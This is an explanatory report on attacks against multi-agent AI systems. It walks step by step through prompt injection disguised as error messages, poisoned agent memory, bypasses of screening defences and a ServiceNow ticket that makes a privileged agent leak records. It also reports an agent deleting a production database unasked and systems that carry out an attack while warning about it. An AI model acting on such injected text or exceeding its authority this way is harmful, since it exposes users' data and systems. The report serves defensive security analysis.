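# Security failures of multi-agent systems: goal hijack, identity escalation and unexpected code execution

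## How agents work together and the three ways they are compromised

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that pass tasks, messages or results to one another. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. It can open a web page, read a file, send an email or run a program. Companies divide work between several agents so that they can handle more of it and so that agents can specialise. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central agent assigns work to other agents, some general and some specialised. The orchestrator is the component that decides which agent acts next, and a subagent is an agent that receives its task from another agent.

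Attackers compromise multi-agent systems in three main ways: planted text changes an agent's goal, an agent acts with authority it should not have, or code runs unexpectedly. All three are easiest to follow in a small system doing a routine task.

### A harmless request

Suppose a company has three agents. The orchestrator takes requests from employees and can only call the other two. The browsing agent opens web pages and files. The code agent writes short programs and runs them on a company server. An employee in the purchasing department asks the system to compare what the company paid for printer paper last year with the supplier's current price list.

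1. The orchestrator's model receives the developers' standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of the two agents it can call. So far it uses no permission except the right to call them.
2. The orchestrator writes a task for the browsing agent: fetch the price list from this address and the purchase records from that folder. The browsing agent's model receives its own standing instructions and this task. It does not receive the employee's original sentence.
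3. The browsing agent opens both. The price list is public. The folder is not, so the agent presents the employee's access token. Such a token is a credential, meaning a token, key or cloud role that proves an identity to other software and carries its permissions. The full text of the supplier's page is now part of the model's input.
4. The browsing agent sends back a report, and the orchestrator's input now contains the supplier's words too, copied or paraphrased.
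5. The orchestrator gives the figures to the code agent and asks for the difference. The code agent writes a few lines and runs them under a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. The company's engineers gave that account access to several departments' databases, because other jobs need it.
6. The code agent returns a number, the orchestrator turns it into a sentence, and the employee learns that paper has become four per cent cheaper.

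Nothing went wrong here, but the supplier's text, or something derived from it, reached all three models even though the supplier has no account on the system. The employee's request also started a program that could have opened other departments' databases, which she has no right to open.

### Why the supplier's text can act as an order

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows that instruction instead of scoring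 the CV.

David C wrote the post because he kept meeting security engineers who mistook prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, which they already knew how to fix. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor typed, so the database can never interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Its input is one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and all it does is predict the next token from the sequence so far. The developers' instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's page are all part of that sequence.

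Developers can mark which text is data and train a model to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. David C grants that these methods make attacks harder, but he objects that the underlying technology does not itself distinguish instructions from data. In his view, the methods therefore make a model more likely to ignore orders hidden in data but cannot guarantee that it will. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways.

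In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agents and security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give much the same diagnosis. The software around the model combines text from sources with very different levels of authority into a single context, and the model cannot reliably tell which source each sentence came from. They also expect the weakness to persist, but they cite David C's post for this, so their view is not quite independent of his. He says only that it is very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. That is a judgement about how current models work, and nobody has proved that every future model must share the flaw.

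An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it new instructions. Xu and colleagues treat false evidence as a separate weakness, in which an attacker feeds fabricated facts to an agent that does not check what it reads. For example, if a supplier posts a false price list, three agents can do exactly what the employee asked and still produce a false comparison. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch this because the page contains none.

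### Three entries on the OWASP list

In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. OWASP is a nonprofit community whose earlier top-ten lists became a common baseline for security teams. More than 100 people contributed to the new list, including reviewers from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP's other material includes FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. Three of the list's ten entries correspond to the three failures above.

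In a goal hijack, an attacker changes what an agent or system is trying to do. It is the list's first entry, ASI01. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work on the list, illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails a company a message containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the agent instead sends the messages and earlier attachments to someone outside the company, without the employee having to click on anything.

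Identity escalation means that an agent, or an attacker acting through it, gains the identity or permissions of a more powerful user, agent or account. OWASP calls it Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly defines it as covering delegated trust, inherited credentials and chains of roles. In an example constructed by Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the site where many companies keep their source code. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestration agent that should have had few rights. An attacker sends that second agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list, gives a named case for both goal hijack and code execution, but mentions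 only "leaked credentials" for identity abuse.

Unexpected code execution (ASI05) means that an agent runs code or commands that neither its user nor its operator intended. The named case is Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. The security firm Positive Security showed that when Auto-GPT visited an attacker-controlled web page, text on the page could lead it to run the attacker's commands. Those commands ran inside a container, a form of sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what running code can reach), and then used configuration mistakes to break out onto the host computer. Running code is the code agent's job, so the activity looks normal. The attack differs from a legitimate task, such as Tuesday's price comparison, because the code does what the attacker wants.

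One failure can lead to the next. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on the supplier's price page, and the browsing agent copies it into its report as if it were a note about the prices. The orchestrator's model treats the instruction as part of the job and writes a new task for the code agent, which is a goal hijack. The code agent runs a program the attacker designed, which is unexpected code execution. The program runs under the service account, so it can read databases that neither the employee nor the supplier can access, which is identity escalation. If the program also sends the account's credential to the attacker, the attacker may be able to use the account without going through the agents.

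That chain works only if the browsing agent passes the text on, the orchestrator acts on it, and the service account can reach something worth stealing. The steps can also happen in a different order. The GitHub example begins with a leaked token, and an attacker with a stolen credential could use it to plant text in files that other agents will read later.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, some programs had more permissions than the people who ran them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. That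 directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. A confused deputy is a component, like this compiler, that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks it. Hardy pointed out that the code for the debugging output was correct until someone widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated reason. He also considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but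 then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file.

His own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He would have none for the billing file, so he could not have asked the compiler to damage it.

The code agent in the example is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It carries out a task from the orchestrator on behalf of an employee, using a service account with wider access than hers. David C applies Hardy's term to language models and argues that their case is worse. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and designers can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes. Hardy's compiler accepted a bad file name, but it did not take new instructions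 from the source code it was translating, whereas an agent can take them from anything it reads.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of all the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would severely restrict the price comparison. Once the browsing agent opened the supplier's page, it would have only the supplier's rights, and so would the orchestrator and the code agent when the text was passed to them. The code agent could still do the subtraction, but it would lose its access to the databases.

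### What several agents add

A single agent with all these tools would be open to everything described so far, and splitting the work among several agents can help. A browsing agent that cannot run programs is less useful to an attacker than one that can. This is why systems follow least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. The benefit disappears if messages between agents carry the attacker's instruction from the browsing agent to one that can run programs.

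Messages between agents are a good way to deliver hidden instructions, because developers who expect malicious content from the open web may not expect it from their own subagent. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, a malicious research assistant hides instructions in its reply to a financial assistant, which then buys ten shares without authorisation. The user sees a news summary with no sign of the purchase. OWASP has a separate entry, ASI07, for messages that an attacker forges, alters or replays, and Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages so that the recipient can verify the sender. A signature would not have protected the financial assistant if the research assistant really sent the reply. It would not help in the price comparison either, where an uncompromised browsing agent passes on content from a malicious page.

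Credentials also spread more easily when there are more agents to share them. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's commentary on the entry, describes a powerful manager agent that gives a worker agent with a narrow job its full access instead of only the part the job requires. It also describes an agent that stores a credential in memory, where a later session misuses it. In May 2026, CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI, which lists privilege escalation among the new risks (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the agencies warn that giving agents too many permissions can make a single compromise more damaging.

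Delegation also makes it hard to tell where a task came from. By the time the code agent receives its task, the employee's own words are two steps back, and the agent has nothing to compare the task with. A task that began as an injected sentence arrives in the same form, from the same orchestrator, as any other. An investigator later has similar difficulty tracing the task back to its source. Xu and colleagues argue that responsibility in such systems is spread over so many roles and shared files that explaining a bad outcome means tracing several components. They also argue that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. Sotiropoulos's illustration of a cascading failure, ASI08, involves no attacker. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents downstream accept the alert and cut off the company's own network.

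It is much less clear how often any of this happens. Xu and colleagues surveyed work mainly from 2022 to 2025. They consider defences for single models well established, but research on interactions between agents largely exploratory.

### How strong the evidence is

Evidence for these failures comes in three grades, which are easily confused. The first is the laboratory experiment, in which researchers attack a system they set up themselves. Experiments on control-flow hijacking, where the attacker manipulates which agents the orchestrator calls and in what order, belong to this grade. They can show that a mechanism works, and how often, under stated conditions, but a company's deployment may not share those conditions.

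The second grade is a flaw that someone demonstrates on a product. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports one from July 2026. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by forging a mouse click. The agent never checked whether the click was real, and the forged click could make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is a confused deputy without any prompt injection. The demonstration shows that software in people's browsers would have acted on a forged click, but not that an attacker ever used one.

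The third grade is an incident with real effects. Sotiropoulos cites an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database, with no attacker involved. Incidents show that harm is possible, but they seldom show how often an attack succeeds, so a careful experiment can be a better source for that. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe all the cases behind the OWASP list as "lived experience", without distinguishing the Auto-GPT demonstration from the Replit deletion.

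Many of the reports come from firms that sell agent security. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, publishes attacks on agents, and the company's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches its Prisma AIRS product to the OWASP list entry by entry. Microsoft matches Copilot Studio and Agent 365 to the list in the same way. Katz, a co-lead of the list, works for the security company Tenable, and one of the endorsements printed with OWASP's press release also advertises the endorser's product.

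These firms' commercial interest doesn't make their findings false. They employ people who know how to find such flaws, and a working demonstration is hard to fake once the product's maker has examined it. The commercial interest is more likely to affect claims about how widespread a problem is and severity ratings, which often come from the finder (Manifold rated its own discovery "high", or "critical" in one setting). Product makers have an incentive to understate both. A finding is more reliable when the maker has confirmed and fixed the flaw, or when someone with no commercial interest has reproduced it.

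## A web page that makes a group of agents run code

In the price comparison, the browsing agent cannot run programs and the code agent never opens a web page. This division should keep a hostile page away from the company's server. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested whether it does in a laboratory experiment, using three frameworks that developers use to build such systems. In roughly half or more of their attempts, a web page made the system run a program the attacker had chosen. They published the experiment in March 2025 and revised the paper that September.

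### The attack as a detour

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can send the second a task or a result. The printer-paper system has three nodes and four arrows. Arrows run in both directions between the orchestrator and each of its two subagents, but none joins the browsing agent to the code agent.

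When the system works on a request, it produces a trace, which is the sequence of actions its agents take. Call the trace that the employee's request should produce a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. At some step k an agent reads text that an attacker controls. The attack is an input that replaces the rest of the trace, so that the system carries out

a₁, …, aₖ, bₖ₊₁, …, bₘ

where the b's are actions the attacker wants, among them the running of a program. Up to step k nothing is out of order. The employee wanted the page read, and an agent read it.

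This is control-flow hijacking, and the graph shows why permissions between agents do little against it. Every message in the new trace travels along a connection that the engineers intended, so a check on whether the orchestrator may call the code agent would pass. The attack depends on a path from an agent that reads outside text to an agent that runs code, and such a path exists if both report to one orchestrator. Cutting the path would stop the attack, but it would also stop every legitimate task that needs both agents. The same research group later worked on defences that try to avoid losing those tasks.

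### How an error report becomes an order

The orchestrator receives the browsing agent's report on the supplier's page, not the page itself. The report contains data, which is the content the employee asked for, and metadata about how the work went, such as whether the page loaded, the folder was locked, or another agent will have to take over. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to decide which agent acts next.

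Older software keeps content and status separate. When a web browser fetches a page, the server reports success or failure in a numeric code separate from the page's text, so a page that contains the words "access denied" does not count as a failed request. A subagent's report usually combines content and status in a passage of prose, and a model has to work out which is which.

The attack exploits this confusion. In the printer-paper system it would go as follows.

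1. The attacker fills the supplier's page with text that looks like an error message. According to this text, the price list is unavailable until someone runs a short program, which the text includes.
2. The browsing agent reports that it met an error and passes on the remedy. It has not followed an order, and as a description of the page its report is accurate.
3. The orchestrator's model takes the report as news of a failed step. Getting round failed steps is the orchestrator's job, and it has an agent that runs programs, so it writes that agent a task.
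4. The code agent treats the task like any other and runs the program.

The attacker's text was data when the browsing agent read it, but had become metadata by the time it reached the orchestrator. Hardy's compiler received the bad file name directly from the customer, whereas the orchestrator receives the bad request from another agent that it has every reason to trust and that has done nothing wrong.

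### What the experiment found

The three frameworks were CrewAI, MetaGPT and Microsoft's AutoGen, all open source. Triedman and colleagues tried three of AutoGen's orchestrators. Magentic-One keeps a plan and revises it when a step fails, Selector has a model choose the next agent from the conversation so far, and Round-Robin gives each agent its turn in a fixed order. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A full set for one model with one orchestrator was 60 runs, ten for each combination of three wordings of the false error and two versions of the user's request.

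The term "control-flow hijacking" only loosely fits attacks on Round-Robin, which runs agents in a fixed order that a web page cannot change. The code runner gets its turn regardless, so the attacker only has to get malicious content into the conversation before then.

In the March 2025 version, the web attack succeeded on average in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Older prompt-injection templates, which directly instruct the model to do something else, had success rates near zero. According to the revised version's abstract, web attacks succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, and attacks on some pairings of model and orchestrator succeeded every time.

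The March averages appear to contain a mistake. The paper gives 58 per cent for the web attack on Magentic-One, but the plain mean of the individual results is about 67. The individual web results for AutoGen's other two orchestrators average about 70 and 77 per cent, both above the top of the printed range. The results for an attack from a local file average about 58, 64 and 58 per cent across the same three orchestrators, so the most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the averages for web pages and local files. If so, the web attack on AutoGen was more effective than the paper's headline range suggests, and a hostile web page was more dangerous than a hostile local file. The main finding holds either way, but the 58 per cent given for web attacks on Magentic-One is probably the figure for local files.

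Triedman and colleagues also delivered the attack through images, and used it to steal data as well as run code. A container does not protect the files that the user put inside it for the agents to work on. If the hostile program can reach the internet, it can send those files out.

A company whose code agent had no network access, or whose staff had to approve each program, would see different rates. The experiment is useful because it compares two attacks on the same systems, which ignored the familiar kind of injected instruction but ran the attacker's program when the text looked like a technical fault.

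### One agent refuses and the system carries on

The paper includes transcripts in which an agent refused to act on the malicious content, or warned that it was dangerous, and the system ran the code anyway. This can happen because the orchestrator is separate from the agent that refuses. It receives the refusal as one more message, and nothing requires it to treat that message as a veto. It can just as easily treat the refusal as another failed step to work around.

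One of these refusals occurred in a run that began with an older injection template, not a false error. It is good evidence that one agent's refusal does not bind the others, but it is not an example of the new attack overcoming a refusal.

The transcripts show that a team of agents can run malware even when the underlying model declines to do so on its own. A vendor's claim that its model declines to run malware, even if true, therefore doesn't assure a customer that a team of such models will decline too. A handful of transcripts can't show how often teams fail in this way, but later experiments on other attacks give some idea.

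### Newer models

All four models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. Two later experiments are similar enough to be informative.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025. Their system had two agents. The first answered questions from a store of documents, and the second had a terminal and carried out any instructions the first sent it. The researchers hid an instruction in one document, in tiny white text on a white background, and then asked an innocent question that led the first agent to retrieve it. With all 18 models, the second agent installed and ran the planted malware. The user still got a correct answer and saw nothing wrong.

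The paper's figure of 100 per cent is the share of models counted as vulnerable, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the malicious text up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. If the runs were independent, a model on which the attack succeeded only one time in twenty would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of being counted as vulnerable.

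Lupinacci and colleagues also tested a single agent that had both the documents and the terminal, and 15 of the 18 models ran the malware. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not, because they recognised the request as malicious. Those three also ran it when the job was split between two agents. The researchers built the agents identically in both arrangements, and they conclude that models trust a fellow agent more than they trust a person or a document.

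The second agent may instead have run the command because it saw less evidence of an attack, not because it placed more trust in another agent. Its whole job was to execute what the first agent sent, and it received only the command, without the suspicious text around it. Although the result for the computer's owner is the same either way, distinguishing the two explanations would require a test in which a human user sent the second agent the same command on its own.

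*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) used newer models and a scenario closer to that of Triedman and colleagues, though the attacker stole login tokens rather than running code. The study used a simulated web and a CrewAI system with separate agents for tasks such as shopping, research and handling files. The user asks the system to buy something and, if anything goes wrong, to look online for a fix and apply it. At the checkout, the shop returns an error. The research agent finds a forum post that the attacker planted, which recommends saving the current session data to a file and uploading it to a "validation" service. The attacker controls that service, and the file contains the tokens that keep the user logged in.

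The error here comes from the shop itself, and only the fix is false. The user has also told the system in advance to apply what it finds, which makes the attack easier. But Malla and Siby gave the same request, tools and web pages to a single agent, so their results show the effect of splitting the work among several agents. They ran two other attacks. In one, a fake Amazon login page prompts for the user's saved password. The other traps agents in a loop that cannot occur with a single agent.

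| Model | Token theft, one agent | Token theft, several agents | Password theft, one agent | Password theft, several agents | Delegation loop, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% | 50% |

Each figure pools 36 runs, split equally between ordinary instructions, added security rules and a mode that makes agents plan before they act. Small gaps therefore mean little. For example, GPT-5.4's figures of 58 and 67 per cent for token theft are only three runs apart.

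Two of the gaps between single agents and teams are too wide to dismiss. Sonnet 4.6 gave up the tokens in 2 of 36 runs as a single agent and in 21 as a team. GPT-5.4 leaked the password in most of its team runs but only a minority of its single-agent runs. Malla and Siby attribute this to each agent seeing only part of the task. In the token theft, the file agent saved the session data itself, but when it was later told to upload the file, it no longer had any record of the contents, so the upload looked routine.

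GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern on token theft. Malla and Siby read the logs of the two GPT models' failed multi-agent runs and found that in 22 of 26, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool for the next step. These errors, rather than greater caution, stopped the attack, so a system that coordinated better might well be more vulnerable.

The figures for Sonnet 4.6 also show that a warning does not mean the attack failed. Across all 72 token-theft runs, the final answer warned the user of an attack in 94 per cent, and the tokens leaked in 32 per cent. Only four runs had no warning, so at least 19 of the 23 leaks came with one, and at least 17 of those were in the multi-agent version. In these runs, the system told the user about the attack after carrying it out. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 transcripts, but here it occurs on a newer model and often enough to count.

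The delegation loop hijacks control flow without stealing data or running a malicious program. A shopping agent follows a link to a review site, which asks for the agent's role and says that a second agent must verify the visit. The second agent opens another page controlled by the attacker, which says that the first agent must complete a survey as a new task. The second agent delegates the survey to the first, which is still waiting for the second to finish. CrewAI cannot resolve this circular call, and the run crashes. Runs with Sonnet 4.6 never crashed, and the model flagged the request as suspicious in 92 per cent of them. Without the added security rules, however, it gave the first site its role every time, and Malla and Siby suspect that a subtler second page could exploit this.

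Newer models are still vulnerable, but how vulnerable they are varies considerably by model and by attack. These results don't provide a 2026 figure for the original attack, so the 2024 percentages are best read as evidence that the mechanism works, not as an estimate for a system built today.

### Whether this is something other than prompt injection

Triedman and colleagues argue that control-flow hijacking differs from prompt injection. Their attacks succeed where the older templates fail, even when no individual agent is susceptible to direct or indirect injection. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a July 2025 post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, credits them with the discovery but classifies it as a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow.

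Trail of Bits has the better argument. The orchestrator's model read an attacker's text and followed the instructions in it. Another agent relayed that text accurately, which makes the injection indirect, but it is still an injection. The underlying weakness is also the one David C describes.

The near-zero score of the older templates doesn't settle the question either. Those templates differ from the false error in both wording and target, and they are well known, so developers may have trained models to ignore them. In the two-agent system of Lupinacci and colleagues, a planted order got through with every model at least once. The false remedy of Malla and Siby worked more than half the time on three of their four models with only one agent and no orchestrator to mislead. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from pairing a believable technical problem with a believable solution,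 which would work on a single agent too.

This attack still differs from ordinary prompt injection, in which one can point to the agent that disobeyed. Here the browsing agent describes what it saw, the orchestrator responds to an error and the code agent follows its instructions, and each would look fine if tested alone. The false error is also closer to what Xu and colleagues call false evidence than to an order. The flaw is old, but testing each agent separately could miss it, which is a good practical reason to give this form its own name.

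### What Trail of Bits built

With its post, Trail of Bits released pajaMAS, a set of small demonstrations built on Google's Agent Development Kit. The first recreates Triedman and colleagues' arrangement of an orchestrator, a web agent and a code agent. They had not tested Google's framework, so the demonstration is an independent check of their work. When the user asks for a summary of a page, the attacker's code runs.

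The route differs slightly because Google's kit gives agents a tool for transferring work to one another. In the demonstration, the web agent passes the job directly to the code agent. This adds an arrow to the graph and means the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the orchestrator. It also makes the case look more like ordinary injection, since the web agent itself follows the attacker's instructions. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and does not name the models, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible on a second company's framework, but not how reliable they are.

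The other demonstrations go beyond a single hostile page. In one, the web agent can save user preferences, and a hostile page disguises an instruction as one. The instruction tells the agent to pass any code it sees on a website to the code agent without asking. The web agent saves it. Later, the user asks about an unrelated page on birds that contains code, and the system runs that code. Because the attack and its effect occur on separate visits, an investigator who looked only at the second visit would find no instruction on the page to explain why the code ran.

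Another demonstration uses the same trick to steal data. After storing the false preference, the agent opens a page of medical records, which stay in the model's input. The next page contains an unfinished program. The agent completes it with the medical data and passes it to the code agent, which runs it and sends the data out without any agent needing to break out of a sandbox. Trail of Bits uses this to illustrate what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one system.

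Loops in the graph let an attack build on itself. In this system the code agent can create web pages and the web agent can visit them. One demonstration starts with a page whose code, once run, puts up a second page on the user's own machine. The code agent then sends the web agent to that page, where it picks up the lasting preference to run any code it finds. The attacker supplied only the first page. (Prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next are a separate matter, taken up later.)

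The post also asserts that more capable models show higher attack rates, but that now looks doubtful as a general rule. In the 2026 results, Sonnet 4.6 resisted the token theft and the delegation loop better than Sonnet 4.5, although it was just as easy to phish.

Trail of Bits also tested a defence that a developer could add quickly, in which a model screens text from the web before the web agent acts on it. The attacker got around it by putting the instruction in the link instead of the page, after the # sign, where an address normally names a section of the page. A user who pastes such a link without reading it passes the instruction to the agent. The code ran because the check covered only text from the web, not the address.

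## ServiceNow: a support ticket that recruits other agents

Researchers built the systems described so far to attack them. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the software-security firm AppOmni, published a similar attack on a commercial product. Companies keep help-desk tickets and other internal records on ServiceNow's platform, whose Now Assist component runs AI agents. Costello filed a support ticket as a user with very few rights. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket to a place where the first user could read it.

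### How the agents find each other

In the printer-paper system, engineers decided which agents could send work to which. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can cooperate even if nobody has placed them in a common workflow. When one agent cannot finish a request alone, the platform looks for another that can, a process AppOmni calls agent discovery. It depends on three conditions, and Now Assist met all of them by default.

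1. The language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, or one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it.
2. The agents have to belong to the same team. Now Assist grouped agents into one team automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
3. Each agent has to carry the setting "discoverable", which Now Assist switched on when someone published the agent.

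The AiA ReAct Engine then works in the background, managing the flow of information and delegating tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator, also in the background, searches the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. Together, the two components do the job of the single orchestrator in the printer-paper example.

Agent discovery can add unintended arrows to Triedman and colleagues' graph. An administrator who publishes a harmless ticket-reading agent and a powerful record-editing agent to the same assistant connects them, even if no job needs both.

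### The ticket

Costello used two agents that came with the product. One read and summarised tickets to categorise IT incidents. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in the platform's task tables, which include tickets. He deployed both where only an administrator could use them, and created a second user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

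1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket with an instruction in its description, addressed to any agent that might read it. Before finishing its task, the agent had to copy the description of an earlier ticket into this one. If it could not do that itself, it could look for other agents that could.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent had to read the description to do so, and the instruction entered its model's input.
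3. The agent sought help with the copying, and discovery led to the Record Management agent.
4. The Record Management agent read the earlier ticket and wrote its contents into the new one.
5. The low-privileged user, who owned the new ticket, opened it and read them.

The two tickets had consecutive numbers, so an attacker could have named the target without ever seeing it.

Costello calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker's text stays in a stored record until an agent working for someone else reads it. It is a form of indirect injection, and it threatens any agent that reads fields filled in by people other than its user, which is most of what help-desk agents do. Unlike the owner of a hostile web page, the attacker needs an account, but companies have to let staff file tickets so that they can report faults.

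The wording also has something in common with the false errors in the laboratory experiments. It presented the copying as a condition for completing the agent's task, rather than telling the agent to abandon that task. The categorisation could go ahead afterwards, so the administrator could still get the result she had asked for.

### Whose permissions apply

The platform's access rules blocked the low-privileged user from opening the earlier ticket directly, but they did not stop the agents, because the agents were not running as that user. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", taking on the identity of whoever invoked it. If it calls a second agent, the platform checks whether that identity may use the second agent, which by default then takes on the same identity. In the demonstration, the administrator's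 permissions passed to the categorising agent and then to the Record Management agent, so every check succeeded without testing the permissions of the person who wrote the ticket.

This design is sensible for ordinary requests, because an employee cannot use an agent to see records she could not open herself. ServiceNow's alternative, a dedicated "AI user" with fixed roles, can give an agent more access than the person calling it has, like the service account in the printer-paper example. But the dynamic user guards only against misuse by the person making the request. The agent becomes a confused deputy when someone else's text directs its work. The rule David C passes on would have stopped the copying, because the agent would have dropped to the privileges of the ticket's author, who had no right to open the earlier ticket.

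Copying a ticket was the mildest result. AppOmni reports that, with more complex prompts, Costello got an agent to assign roles to a malicious user, which could include the administrator role. This identity escalation lasts because the attacker can later sign in as an administrator without using the agents. On an installation set up to send email, Costello could also send the contents of records to an outside address. He describes these variants only briefly. An attacker's options depend on the combined tools of the agents on the team.

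### How much the demonstration establishes

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection, Now Assist Guardian, was on throughout the tests, but it may not have been set to block attacks. ServiceNow's 2026 documentation lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the language models Guardian uses to classify text. According to the July 2025 edition of *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, Guardian detected and logged attempts, and customers could also set it to block the response. AppOmni does not say which mode Costello used. If Guardian was only logging, it may have recognised the attack and let it through. By March 2026, ServiceNow gave "block and log" as the default action, with detection off by default for some categories of skill, although another edition of the same page describes logging as the default.

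AppOmni published no success rate either, so the ticket may have worked every time or once in many attempts. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. It also found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents. No customer is known to have been attacked this way.

Still, the agents were ServiceNow's own, and the company examined the finding and confirmed the behaviour. (The security firm Pillar claims the first production case for its own work on Google's code repositories.)

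The attack succeeds only if the agents' tools run autonomously, without the user's approval. Costello does not list this among the three defaults, although news reports such as TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* attributed the attack to default settings. In an account of a separate flaw, AppOmni reports that the Record Management agent's tool for creating records required approval. Customers who kept the default settings may therefore have been less exposed than the headlines implied, at least to versions of the attack that create records.

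### Is a dangerous default a vulnerability?

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Costello partly agrees. He told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI".

ServiceNow has a reasonable case for its position. An agent running as an administrator read a record that the administrator was entitled to read. It found another agent through discovery, a feature meant for that purpose. No single line of code was wrong, and customers who disliked the setup could change it.

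But most customers had not chosen the arrangement. AppOmni observes that even most platform administrators don't know the two background components exist. More importantly, the outcome broke a rule the customer had set. The access list barred the low-privileged user from the earlier ticket, but she read it anyway. An access list is supposed to prevent that by any route, direct or indirect. By this test the default was a vulnerability, even though each component behaved as designed.

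ServiceNow has since moved closer to this view. In March 2026, its *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warned that agents which inherit all of a user's roles may increase "the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure", and rated the risk as medium. Agents normally inherited roles this way when Costello ran his tests.

The label has practical consequences, as the separate flaw shows. Costello reported that flaw in October 2025. It let an attacker with no account pose as any ServiceNow user by supplying that person's email address. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow fixed it within a week and emailed its customers. The flaw also received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, which the GCVE database reproduces under the category "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Security teams watch that catalogue for flaws they need to fix, whereas a revised help page reaches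 only the people who happen to read it.

### Supervised execution and separate teams

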